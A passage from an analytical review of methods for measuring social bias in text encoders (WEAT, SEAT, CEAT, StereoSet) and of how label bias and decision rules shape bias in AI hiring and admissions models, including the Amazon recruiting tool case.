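May and colleagues warned against taking the newer encoders' apparently lower bias at face value, partly because some of the study's results made little sense.

One test measures whether a model associates men with maths and women with the arts, and another does the same with science in place of maths. The word lists are the same size and the stereotypes are nearly the same, so the p-values should be similar. Averaged GloVe vectors gave 0.00001 on both sentence tests. But BERT gave 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science, while GPT gave 0.89 for maths and 0.0001 for science. Whether the test finds a stereotype in GPT therefore depends on which of the two word lists is used.

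Three of the tests compare European American and African American names, with fewer words in each successive test. Smaller tests have less power to detect an association, so the p-values should rise. ELMo's p-values on the sentence versions fell instead, from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001.

A programming error probably explains much of ELMo's results. *Mind Your Bias* (2022), a replication study, reports that ELMo's software takes a list of words, but May and colleagues' code gave it each sentence as a single string, so ELMo built its vectors from individual letters. Correcting the error raised the flower effect from 0.42 to 1.18, the effect for racial groups' names from −0.38 to 0.37 and the career effect from −0.38 to 1.38. The error had made an encoder with strong gender associations appear to have none. But the error affected only ELMo, so the odd p-values for BERT and GPT still need another explanation.

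May and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The template sentences may carry more meaning than they intended, so that "This is" and "is here" interact differently with different words. Or cosine similarity may be a poor measure of how these encoders represent similarity, in which case the test's results might not hold in real applications.

The choice of vector supports the second explanation. Reimers and Gurevych later found that cosines between BERT's opening-marker vectors match human similarity ratings far worse than cosines between averaged GloVe vectors do. If those cosines barely track meaning, they can't be a good measure of stereotypes either. In May and colleagues' single-word version of the test, BERT's effect for flowers being more pleasant than insects was only 0.22 and not statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a racial stereotype too.

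The low scores therefore offer little reassurance about modern sentence-embedding models. These models, like InferSent, are trained to give meaningful cosines, and Luo and Glass found more stereotyping in SimCSE than in plain BERT.

May and colleagues' main warning is that SEAT "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence." They point out that these encoders learned from ordinary text without special training to control bias, so it would be unwise to treat a null result as evidence that an encoder is unbiased. This is sensible advice for a company choosing a model, but it also means that no SEAT result could ever count in an encoder's favour, which makes the test a poor way to compare encoders.

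### Looking at the word instead of the sentence

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, argued that tests on sentence vectors missed some of the bias. They kept the template sentences but used the encoder's contextual vector for the inserted word, before any pooling.

Using word vectors instead of sentence vectors changed many results. In the smaller BERT model, the effect for science and arts rose from 0.11 to 1.02, and the effect for careers and families went from −0.74 to 0.67. Across all their models and tests, Tan and Celis found 93 cases where at least one method gave a significant association. Both methods did so in 35 of these cases, only word vectors in 34, and only sentence vectors in 24.

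Tan and Celis conclude that researchers should use both methods, since each detects biases that the other misses. Their results also support the critics' view, because the methods agreed on only 38% of the positive findings despite using the same names, attributes and sentences. If both were measuring one stable property of the encoder, they should agree more often.

Tan and Celis also found many negative effects, which run against the stereotype, and note that none were significant. None could have been, because their p-value is the share of random groupings with a higher statistic than the real one, which is always near 1 for a strongly negative effect. The test therefore can't distinguish a chance result from a real association in the unexpected direction.

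Sentence vectors matter more than word vectors for software that ranks whole documents, because a search system never compares the vector of a name on its own with a job description. If a stereotype appears in the name's vector but not in the pooled sentence vector, it can't affect a ranking by cosine similarity.

Tan and Celis also tested for bias against people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. They compared how close different groups' names were to pleasant words in the smaller BERT's sentence vectors. The effect was 0.94 for European American men against African American men, 0.14 for European American men against European American women, and 1.48 for European American men against African American women, which is more than the other two combined. A test of race alone or gender alone would have understated the association for black women. However, the pattern didn't hold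 for the same model's word vectors, where the last comparison gave only 0.42.

### Sampling thousands of contexts

Template sentences are unlike anything in a résumé. In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) replaced them with real sentences from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014. For each name or attribute word, their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) picks a random comment that contains the word and takes the word's vector in that comment. It then computes WEAT's effect size from these vectors and repeats the process 10,000 times.

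The result is a spread of effect sizes, which CEAT combines into a weighted average:

combined effect = Σ vᵢ · ESᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Here ESᵢ is the effect size in sample i, Vᵢ is the estimated variance within that sample and σ² is the variance between samples. More precise samples get more weight. For example, if two samples have effect sizes of 1.0 and 0.2, within-sample variances of 0.05 and 0.15, and a between-sample variance of 0.05, their weights are 10 and 5, and the combined effect is (10 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.2) / 15 = 0.73. This is a random-effects model, which suits the problem because it assumes that the true effect differs from one context to the next.

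CEAT helps explain why earlier results disagreed. Guo and Caliskan point out that a result from templates is like a few draws from the distribution CEAT measures, so two researchers with different templates could easily get different answers. The combined effect for associating men's names with careers and women's names with families was 1.27 in ELMo, 0.92 in BERT, 0.19 in GPT and 0.36 in GPT-2. On the tests as a whole, GPT-2 had the weakest associations. Guo and Caliskan suggest this is because GPT-2 adapts a word's vector more to its context, which leaves less room for a general stereotype.

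They also built tests for Mexican American women, using attributes such as "maids" and "feisty" that people associate with that group but not with women or Mexican Americans in general. In the comparison with European American men, the effect size was 1.51 in ELMo, the largest in any of their main tests of social groups, and −0.32 in GPT-2.

The choice of sentences matters even with 10,000 samples. Guo and Caliskan ran every test twice, once with fresh random comments and once with a fixed set used for all four models. On one test of racial groups' names, GPT-2's effect was −0.19 with the random comments and 0.09 with the fixed set. BERT's effect for science and arts was −0.07 with the random comments and 0.17 with the fixed set. All four results have p-values below 10⁻³⁰, so each model showed highly significant effects in opposite directions on the same test.

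The p-values are so small because there are 10,000 samples. If the effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of their average is 0.4 / √10,000 = 0.004. A trivial combined effect of 0.02 is then five standard errors from zero, with a p-value below one in a million. With 1,000 samples, the same effect would have a p-value of about 0.11. Guo and Caliskan report five tests that were significant with 10,000 samples but not with 1,000. Extra samples only add new comments with the same names and attributes, so they can help establish that the average for these words isn't exactly zero, but not that other names would give the same result.

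### How much depends on small choices

*Mind Your Bias* reran SEAT, Tan and Celis's version and CEAT on five language models and varied one choice at a time. Small changes often produced different scores. When the test used sentence vectors, only the harmless association between flowers and pleasant words was significant in all five models. Sentence vectors also generally gave weaker effects than word vectors, which casts doubt on whether any of the methods can detect the more complex biases of whole sentences.

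The word lists are also flawed. Names carry information about age and religion as well as race, so a difference between two sets of names may not be about race at all. One list of negative human traits includes "boyish". However, *Mind Your Bias* closely reproduced CEAT's original results, and the findings from different methods looked more alike once the coding errors were fixed, so part of the disagreement came from correctable mistakes.

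Tests that use probabilities instead of cosines have produced conflicting results. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) introduced a test based on BERT's word predictions, similar to the one Bartl and colleagues used, and reported that it matched human biases more consistently than cosines did. But *Mind Your Bias* got fewer significant results from probabilities than from cosines. The probability test also failed on rare words, because BERT's predictions for them were too small for the computer to handle. A hiring audit would need the test to work on rare names.

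*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticizes WEAT for averaging the cosines before it tests for a difference. If a name's cosines with eight career words average 0.40, all eight might be close to 0.40, or four might be 0.10 and four 0.70, and WEAT would treat the two cases alike. When the paper's method keeps the individual cosines, the ranges of uncertainty are fairly wide, and the average differences between stereotyped and neutral words are not very large.

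### Scores without a stated harm

Even a perfectly reliable bias score would need a link to some harm to be evidence of it. Su Lin Blodgett and three colleagues looked for that link in 146 papers for their survey, *Language (Technology) is Power*. Embeddings were the most common subject, with 54 papers. Thirty of the 146 gave allocational harm as a reason for the research, but only four had techniques aimed at it. Another 23 gave only a vague reason or none. One example is the paper by May and colleagues, which says that word embeddings implicate language technology "in scaling up social injustice" without explaining what the injustice is or how embeddings contribute to it.

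Papers on embeddings were especially likely to justify a stereotype score by its supposed effect on a later system, usually résumé filtering. Guo and Caliskan, for example, warn in their opening paragraph that automated résumé screening could spread bias, but their experiments don't involve any résumés.

Blodgett and colleagues also show that researchers have used the phrase "racial bias" for embeddings that place African American names near unpleasant words, for software that gives different emotion scores to sentences with different names, and for filters that rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first two concern how a system treats text about a group, and the last concerns text written by members of the group. An encoder could do well on one and badly on another, so an employer can't tell from a low WEAT score for names how the encoder handles an application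 letter in an unfamiliar dialect.

Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. But people don't read embeddings, so a stereotype in one can demean them only through something they see, such as a page of search results. Researchers who care about that harm therefore need to examine what people see.

### Benchmarks made of stereotype pairs

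StereoSet, the sentence-continuation test that Luo and Glass used, and CrowS-Pairs are widely used alternatives to association tests. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and checks which one a language model assigns a higher probability. Crowd workers wrote the examples for both benchmarks, so the benchmarks cover many more stereotypes than WEAT's short word lists.

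In 2021, Blodgett and another group of colleagues found that many of the sentence pairs in both benchmarks were faulty. Some contained no clear stereotype, some were true, and some differed in more than the group mentioned. In a pair with the last fault, a model might score "My Italian neighbour is loud" higher than "My Swedish colleague is quiet" because of a stereotype about Italians, or because people complain about loud neighbours more often than they praise quiet colleagues. The benchmark would count it as stereotyping either way.

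Faulty pairs add noise to a score and can also skew it if the stereotyped sentence tends to be the more natural one. Two of the three columns in Luo and Glass's comparison came from StereoSet, so their evidence that entailment training reduces stereotyping partly depends on these pairs.

### An audit of models for job matching

The most recent example of these problems is *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, in which Yadav (2026) tested six multilingual embedding models for bias relevant to job matching. Yadav works at the staffing company Randstad but used only public data and none of the company's production models.

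Two of the models, LaBSE and E5-Base, had no further training. Yadav compared two ways of fine-tuning E5 models. The first, binary classification, trains a model to separate relevant pairs of documents from irrelevant ones. The second, knowledge distillation, trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model.

The main test used 99,000 texts from Bias-in-Bios, a collection of real biographies labelled by gender and by one of 28 professions. Within each profession, Yadav computed the cosine similarity between every man's biography and every woman's, then took the average. A higher average was supposed to mean less bias, because the model represented men and women in the same job more similarly.

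Yadav's paper discloses a serious statistical mistake in its first analysis, which treated every pair of biographies as a separate observation. With up to 290 million pairs in a single profession, a difference of 0.0046 between two models had a p-value of practically zero. But the pairs aren't independent. A hundred men and a hundred women make 10,000 pairs, and one unusual biography affects a hundred of them. As few as 34,000 people could produce 290 million pairs.

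In the corrected analysis, Yadav gave each model one score per profession and compared models across the 28 professions with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences tend to go in one direction. Yadav estimated the uncertainty in each profession's score by repeatedly resampling the people instead of the pairs.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Average similarity of men's and women's biographies |
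|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | None | 0.383 |
| E5-Base | None | 0.776 |
| E5-Base | Binary classification | 0.764 |
| E5-Large | Binary classification | 0.719 |
| E5-Base | Knowledge distillation | 0.599 |
| E5-Large | Knowledge distillation | 0.585 |

Binary classification did not significantly change E5-Base's score (p = 0.218). Distillation lowered the score from 0.776 to 0.599. It fell in every profession, which gives the lowest p-value possible with 28 professions (0.000000007). The results for E5-Large are harder to interpret because Yadav had no untrained version of that model and compared it with E5-Base instead.

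The corrected p-value is valid, but it shows only that the similarity really fell, not that the fall has anything to do with gender.

### Why raw cosines are hard to compare

Yadav's measure has no comparison between men and other men, or between women and other women. If distillation made all biographies less similar to each other, the score would fall even if gender played no part. Yadav's own mathematics shows this. The average cosine between the two groups equals the dot product of their average vectors:

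average cos(man, woman) = m̄ · f̄

If men and women in a profession had the same average vector, the score would be the square of that vector's length, which could be almost anything between 0 and 1. A model with no difference between the groups' averages could therefore get any of the scores in the table.

Embedding models differ greatly in how similar they make texts in general. The vectors of many models crowd into a narrow cone, a property that researchers call anisotropy. A simple way to picture it is to split each vector into a part that all texts share and a part of its own, at right angles to the shared part. If every vector has length 1 and the shared part has squared length k, then:

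cos(u, v) = k + (1 − k) · cos(x, y)

Here x and y are the texts' own parts. Suppose their average cosine is 0.25 in each of three models. The full cosine is then 0.775 when k is 0.70, 0.599 when k is 0.465, and 0.385 when k is 0.18. These figures almost match the scores of E5-Base, its distilled version and LaBSE, although the models in the example differ only in the part that all texts share. Yadav warns for the same reason against reading the table literally, which would make LaBSE the most biased of the six models, and compares fine-tuned models only with E5-Base.

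Distillation could plausibly change k. The distilled E5-Base had the original E5-Base as its teacher, so a perfect student would have kept the same cosines. But MarginMSE, which Yadav gives as an example of a distillation objective, trains the student to match the gaps between the teacher's scores rather than the scores themselves. If all the student's cosines fell by the same amount, the gaps wouldn't change and MarginMSE wouldn't penalize the drop.

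Re-centring the space is one way to check. It removes the part the vectors share by subtracting the average vector of all texts from each text's vector before computing the cosines. When Yadav re-centred the space or removed the directions in which the vectors varied most, the difference between the distilled model and E5-Base was unstable and sometimes changed sign. Yadav therefore doesn't treat the fall on its own as conclusive. The abstract is worded less carefully and presents the fall as a significant increase in measured bias.

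The geometry matters less for some uses than for others. If a job description and all the résumés have the same shared part, a change in k alters every cosine but leaves the applicants in the same order, so the fall from 0.776 to 0.599 need not change any shortlist. WEAT's effect size also stays the same, because subtracting one cosine from another cancels the k and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 1 − k.

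This cancellation fails when some words have more of the shared part than others, which is likely, because word frequency affects BERT's vectors. Suppose common names have a cosine of 0.9 with the shared direction and rare names have 0.7, while pleasant words have 0.9 and unpleasant words 0.8. The shared direction then adds 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.09 to a common name's association with pleasant words, but only 0.07 to a rare name's. Common names would score as more pleasant even if the rest of the vectors contained no stereotype. This is a particular risk in tests of African American names, some of which are rare in the training text.

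### The evidence from StereoSet

Yadav's remaining argument against distillation depends on StereoSet scores. The score is the average cosine similarity between contexts and their stereotyped completions, minus the average between the same contexts and their anti-stereotyped completions. Zero means no preference, and an asterisk marks a score that differs significantly from zero.

| Category | E5-Base | After binary classification | After distillation |
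|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 0.0018 | −0.0002 | 0.0129* |
| Gender | −0.0017 | 0.0142 | 0.0132* |
| Race | 0.0094* | 0.0135 | −0.0004 |
| Religion | 0.0043 | −0.0199 | −0.0019 |

The result for professions is the strongest, with a p-value of 0.0004, which would remain significant after a strict correction for the 24 tests that Yadav ran across all six models. A change in geometry doesn't easily explain it either. In the example above, moving k from 0.70 to 0.465 would multiply every gap by about 1.8, which would raise the score for professions from 0.0018 to only 0.003.

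The other categories don't support the claim that distillation is worse than binary classification. For gender, the model trained with binary classification scored higher than the distilled one (0.0142 against 0.0132), although only the lower score is statistically significant. For race, distillation removed the preference that E5-Base had. Yadav tested each score against zero but didn't test the models against each other, so a significant score for one model and a nonsignificant score for another doesn't show that the two differ.

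Even the score for professions is an average difference of about 0.013 in cosine similarity, measured on short sentences from a benchmark with known faults. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants with evenly spread scores, a shift of that size would move someone by about 65 places. But that assumes the shift is as large for a full résumé, and Yadav's audit didn't rank any résumés.

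## The view that labels and decision rules matter more than the encoder

An encoder's training doesn't show which applicants an employer should hire. Employers supply that information when they train a classifier or scoring model on past decisions. If those decisions were unfair, a model that reproduces them accurately will be unfair too, whatever the encoder learned from the web. This unfairness in past decisions is called label bias.

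On this view, an employer should worry less about the encoder than about the labels, the rest of the training data and the rule that uses scores to decide who gets an interview. The view hardly applies to software that ranks résumés by cosine similarity alone, because that software doesn't learn from past decisions.

### Changing the encoder and the training data separately

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that stereotypes from pre-training survive fine-tuning and cause harm in the finished system. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 Bias-in-Bios biographies with the pronouns removed and, separately, to classify about 130,000 comments by Wikipedia editors as toxic or harmless.

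They measured bias before and after fine-tuning. For the biographies, they measured how strongly RoBERTa associated each occupation with "she" or "he" in template sentences, then how often the fine-tuned classifier recognized women in an occupation compared with men. The classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognize a male surgeon as a female one. For the comments, they measured how negative RoBERTa's predictions were after phrases such as "a gay person is", then how often the fine-tuned classifier flagged harmless comments that mentioned any of 50 identity terms.

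Steed and colleagues then altered the encoder. They added random noise to its embeddings, applied a debiasing method called SentDebias, or skipped pre-training and started from random weights. These changes made little difference to the finished biography classifier. Without pre-training, the classifier's pattern of bias across occupations correlated at 0.93 with the ordinary model's. With SentDebias at 50 times its normal strength, the correlation was 0.96.

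The training data explained much more of the variation in the classifier's bias than RoBERTa's original bias did. Across occupations, the original bias alone accounted for 3.1% of that variation, and adding the share of women in each occupation's training biographies raised this to 50%. For the comments, adding how often human raters had marked comments containing each term as toxic raised the figure from 7.3% to about 29%.

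For the comments, the encoder's original bias mattered almost as much as the data when Steed and colleagues used the unaltered pre-trained model, the one a company would use. In their regression for that model, a large increase in the original bias against a term went with a 5.9% rise in false flags, and a ten-point increase in the term's share of toxic mentions went with a 6.5% rise. The gap was wider when they pooled all the versions of the model, with rises of 3.7% and 6.3%.

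The labels in the biography experiment are people's real occupations, which nobody had to judge, so it doesn't test the effect of unfair judgements in labels either. The number of women in each job varied, so the result shows that the make-up of the training data matters.

### When fixing the training data didn't help

Steed and colleagues tested whether changing the training data removes bias, as it should if the data cause most of it. They dropped biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. The classifier's pattern of bias barely changed, with a correlation of 0.94 between the results before and after.

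They also deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term. A model without pre-training then lost its original pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.09), but the pre-trained model kept it (0.93). The pre-trained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic even though the word no longer appeared in its training comments. It must have learned this association in pre-training, which is good evidence that encoders pass on stereotypes from the web.

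Other researchers have found more transfer than Steed and colleagues did. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that reducing an encoder's bias with an extra round of fine-tuning can also reduce bias in later tasks. For image models, *From Global to Local* (2025) cites work in which bias from pre-training mattered only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or biased. Many employers have only a few hundred past applications for a given job, so their data may well be both scarce and biased.

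Fine-tuning also changes the encoder's weights, so it can overwrite what the encoder learned before. Many systems leave the weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied this case with chatbot-style language models, adapted with written instructions instead of fine-tuning. The models had to decide which of two workers a pronoun referred to. Across 40 occupations, the models' gender bias with the instructions had a correlation of at least 0.94 with their bias without them.

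A correlation that high shows that the pattern of bias stayed the same, but its size can still change. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, instructions alone reduced the average gap between sentences with male and female pronouns from 22 percentage points to 10. An employer who trains a scoring model on stored embeddings is an intermediate case, because the encoder stays fixed but the scoring model still learns from past decisions.

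### Adding a known bias to admissions scores

Label bias in real decisions is hard to measure because nobody knows what the fair decisions would have been. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, avoided this problem by adding the bias themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions staff had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then drew a random number for each applicant, with an average of b and a standard deviation of 1, and added it to men's scores and subtracted it from women's. With b = 1, men gain one point on average and women lose one.

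They encoded each applicant's essays, recommendation letters, résumé and transcripts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and kept the first 250 numbers of the vector for each type of document. They then trained a ridge regression to predict the altered scores. Ridge regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with a penalty on large weights so that it doesn't fit noise.

To measure the bias of the result, Isley and colleagues used a language model to make a male and a female version of each application. It changed names, pronouns, titles and other explicit signs of gender, such as sorority membership, but left college majors and career interests unchanged. They defined bias as the average predicted score of the male versions minus that of the female versions.

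### How much of the label bias gets through

Suppose a model sees only an application's embedding, x, from which the probability that the applicant is a man is π(x). The altered score is too high by b on average if the applicant is a man and too low by b if she is a woman. The expected error is therefore b · π(x) − b · (1 − π(x)), or 2b · π(x) − b. If μ(x) is what the model would predict from fair scores, its prediction from the altered ones is:

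prediction = μ(x) − b + 2b · π(x)

With b = 1, an applicant whose embedding gives a 95% probability of being a man gets 0.9 points too many. One with a 5% probability gets 0.9 too few, and one at 50% gets the right score. Subtracting the female version's prediction from the male version's gives Isley and colleagues' main result:

bias = Δμ + 2b · Δπ

Here Δμ is the baseline bias, the difference that would remain if the model learned from fair scores. Δπ is how much, on average, changing the gender cues moves the predicted probability of being a man. Isley and colleagues estimated Δμ at −0.64 ± 0.56 and Δπ at 0.91 ± 0.01. With b = 1, the bias is −0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18 points in favour of men.

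| Average advantage b | Gap added to the labels | Part the model passes on | Total bias in the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 4.55 | 3.91 |

The model therefore passes on 91% of any gap in the labels. This part of the estimate is precise, and almost all the uncertainty in the total comes from the baseline. Isley and colleagues don't specify whether their ± figures are one standard error or two. The 95% range for the bias at b = 1 is about 0.6 to 1.7 points if they are two standard errors, and about 0.1 to 2.3 if they are one, in which case the baseline can't be distinguished from zero.

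When Isley and colleagues admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions, the share of women fell to almost nothing at b = 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men replaced more qualified women.

The formula assumes that the unfairness depends only on gender. Real reviewers might mark down mothers but not other women, or mark women down only for quantitative courses. A model could still learn such a bias, but 2b · Δπ would no longer give its size.

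### Why the encoder still matters

The formula multiplies label bias by Δπ, which would be zero if the embedding contained no information about gender. Unfair labels therefore add bias to the predictions here only because the embedding does contain that information.

text-embedding-3-large reveals this almost perfectly. Isley and colleagues trained a model to predict gender from its embeddings and got an AUC of 99.6%. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman, so 50% would be guessing. For race, which they coded as white or non-white, the AUC was 91.9%.

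Choosing another encoder offers limited protection against bias. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) compared nine encoders, from GloVe to text-embedding-3-large, on 24,000 synthetic CVs. With each encoder, a classifier could predict gender from the CV with at least 96.9% accuracy.

The choice of encoder still makes some difference. When Isley and colleagues switched to an open encoder, mxbai-embed-large-v1, the AUC for gender was nearly as high at 98.2%, but Δπ was only 0.67. The same two-point gap in the labels would add 1.34 points of bias instead of 1.82. An employer would therefore need to know how strongly a name or pronoun affects the prediction, as well as whether the encoder reveals gender.

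None of this requires a stereotype, so an encoder could have a Δπ of 0.91 and still score as neutral on an association test. This concession therefore gives little support for choosing encoders by their WEAT scores.

### Bias from fair labels

The baseline in the formula shows that a model can be biased even when its labels are fair. Isley and colleagues trace this to facts that matter for the decision but are missing from the embedding. If such a fact is more common in one gender, the model can use gender as a rough substitute for it, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

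Suppose programming experience is worth 5 points in a fair score, and 60% of male applicants have it but only 20% of female applicants do. Suppose the embedding encodes gender but not programming experience. Men's fair scores are then higher by 5 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 2 points on average, and a regression adds those 2 points to the score of anyone who appears to be a man. A woman with programming experience gets 2 points less than a man with the same record. If the embedding included programming experience, gender would no longer help the regression predict the fair score.

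For a linear model with many inputs, the general formula is:

bias = sᵀ Var(R)⁻¹ Cov(R, Y)

R is the embedding, Y is the fair score and s is the average change in the embedding when the gender cues change from female to male. The rest of the formula is the list of weights that a regression learns from fair scores. The bias is zero if changing the cues doesn't move the embedding, or moves it only in directions to which the regression gives zero weight.

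The −0.64 in the admissions data may have the same cause, though it favoured women. When Isley and colleagues gave the model a detailed list of facts about each application alongside the embedding, it no longer favoured women. This suggests that the women had strengths the embedding represented poorly, so the first model scored them higher for being women instead.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon abandoned the best-known biased hiring tool. According to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a team began building it in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations. They trained the models on résumés from the previous ten years, mostly from men, and taught each one to recognize about 50,000 terms.

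By 2015, Amazon had realized that its hiring tool wasn't rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but couldn't be sure the models wouldn't pick up others.

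Isley and colleagues point out that omitted variables could also have produced this result, which people usually explain as a model copying a male-dominated industry. If the men who applied were more likely to have some relevant experience that the models couldn't detect, the word "women's" would get a negative weight even if Amazon's past decisions had been perfectly fair. This explanation fits Dastin's report that the models gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as the ability to write code in various languages. The models may have relied on style because they had nothing better to use.

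The report doesn't specify what outcome the models predicted, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right. If they predicted whom Amazon had hired, either unfair hiring or omitted variables could explain the penalty. If they identified people who resembled past applicants, the shortage of women would be enough to explain it. In any case, the project started four years before BERT, so this kind of bias doesn't require a modern encoder.

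It is also unclear how much harm the tool did. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Besides its gender bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

### Comparing the remedies

An employer can't redo ten years of hiring decisions to get fairer labels, so Isley and colleagues compared ways to change the model's inputs instead.

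Orthogonalization removes gender from the embedding, for example by deleting the directions that predict it. Isley and colleagues object that if the embedding is completely independent of gender, then so is any decision based on it, and women's share of the admitted class will match their share of the applicants. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants are women, but women make up 120 of the 200 best. A fully orthogonalized model would admit about 100 women, putting the stronger group at a disadvantage. They add that this could count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

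Redaction hides gender cues before encoding by changing "she" to "they" and replacing the name with a placeholder. The male and female versions of an application are then identical, which guarantees a bias of zero on the swap test. But a model could still predict gender from the redacted documents with an AUC of about 81%, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys found gender-prediction accuracies of 74.5% to 80.2% after scrubbing. Suppose the average predicted probability of being male is 0.7 for men and 0.3 for women. With b = 1, label bias would still put men ahead by 2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.8 points, and the swap test wouldn't detect this gap.

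Marginalization scores both versions of each application and averages the results, which guarantees a bias of zero on the swap test. It worked better than most of the alternatives, but it went wrong when the original gap between the two versions' scores had a legitimate cause. With fair labels, the female version of an application scored 0.64 points higher, so averaging with equal weights would take 0.32 points from each woman and give 0.32 to each man. If the gap reflected real strengths that the embedding missed, this penalizes women unfairly.

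As a remedy, Isley and colleagues propose rubric embeddings, which replace the encoder's vector with answers to questions that admissions staff consider relevant. Working with the programme's staff, they drew up 396 measures, of which 335 cover academic record, 39 cover recommendation letters, 14 cover essays and 8 cover work history. OpenAI's GPT-5 models then scored every application on each measure. An applicant's vector might record a calculus grade, years in government work and how clearly the essay was written.

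Models trained on these vectors showed almost no bias in the swap test, however much bias the labels contained. Gender could still be predicted from the vectors, with an AUC of 61.7%, but far less well than from the encoder's output. Of the methods Isley and colleagues tested, this one admitted the highest share of women and the class with the best true scores.

The rubric models were worse than the embedding models at predicting the biased labels and better at predicting the original scores. The extra information in the embeddings mostly helped predict the bias in the labels. An employer who compared the two by their accuracy on past decisions would therefore wrongly choose the embedding models.

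The comparison favours the rubric in one way, because admissions staff supplied both the "true" scores and the rubric's criteria, so it isn't surprising that one predicts the other. Isley and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment with students' first-year grades in quantitative courses instead of the staff scores. The rubric models again chose stronger students than the embedding models, though this test could include only applicants who were admitted and enrolled.

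Rubrics also failed in one experiment, because a rubric can keep out irrelevant facts but can't correct labels that overvalue relevant ones. Instead of favouring men directly, Isley and colleagues added a bias in favour of business, economics and engineering majors, who were disproportionately men. College major is a legitimate item in the rubric, so the model learned to give it too much weight. The swap test still found almost no bias, but the admitted class got worse as the advantage grew, and eventually had lower true scores than the class the embedding model chose.

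Writing a good rubric takes a lot of time and expertise, and the language model that fills it in could itself be biased. Changing the gender cues detectably shifted the model's scores on some measures, though most of the differences were close to zero. Isley and colleagues did not check the results with a second language model.

### From scores to decisions

The share of applicants an employer selects affects how much harm a biased score does. Suppose equal numbers of equally qualified men and women apply. Each group's predicted scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, but label bias has raised the men's average 1.2 points above the women's. With the same encoder, labels and scores, women make up 38% of interviewees if the employer interviews the top half of applicants, 30% if it interviews the top 20%, and 22% if it interviews the top 5%.

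An employer can also change the rule for choosing whom to interview. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. They built two algorithms that predict whether an applicant would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. One selects the applicants with the highest predictions. The other adds a bonus for uncertainty, so that the company learns about kinds of applicants it has rarely interviewed. If one applicant has a predicted chance of 30%, give or take 3 points, and another has 27%, give or take 10, the first algorithm selects the first applicant. The second algorithm adds the margin to each prediction, which gives 33% and 37%, and selects the second applicant.

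| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm that picks the highest predictions | 4.2% | 32% |
| Algorithm with a bonus for uncertainty | 24.3% | 27% |

Compared with the other algorithm, the uncertainty bonus raised the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants almost sixfold and reduced the hiring rate by five percentage points. Both algorithms also selected more women than the recruiters did. The algorithms' hiring rates are estimates, because many of the applicants they selected were never interviewed. For those applicants, Li and colleagues used the results of similar applicants who were interviewed.

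The difference isn't due only to the selection rule, because each algorithm also learned from the people it had chosen earlier, so the two had different training data. Both algorithms also predicted the company's own hiring decisions. If its interviewers were unfair to Black and Hispanic candidates, the bonus would lead to more of those candidates being interviewed, but the algorithm would then learn from the interviewers' decisions.

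## Whether an embedding's bias score predicts what a system does

The three views lead to different predictions about what would happen if researchers made a set of embeddings more or less biased and rebuilt the same system on each version. If encoders pass on their bias, the system's behaviour should change with the embeddings' bias scores. If the scores measure little of importance, or if labels and decision rules matter more, the behaviour should hardly change with the scores.

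### Making embeddings more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) ran this experiment on hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They used word2vec and fastText, which give each word one fixed vector, and changed the bias in two ways. The first, dataset balancing, changes the text before training. To reduce bias, they deleted some sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one about a talented housekeeper who is a "she". To increase it, they deleted sentences that went against the stereotype. The second, Attract-Repel, changes the finished vectors. It pushes "she" and "housekeeper" apart to reduce bias, or pulls them together to increase it.

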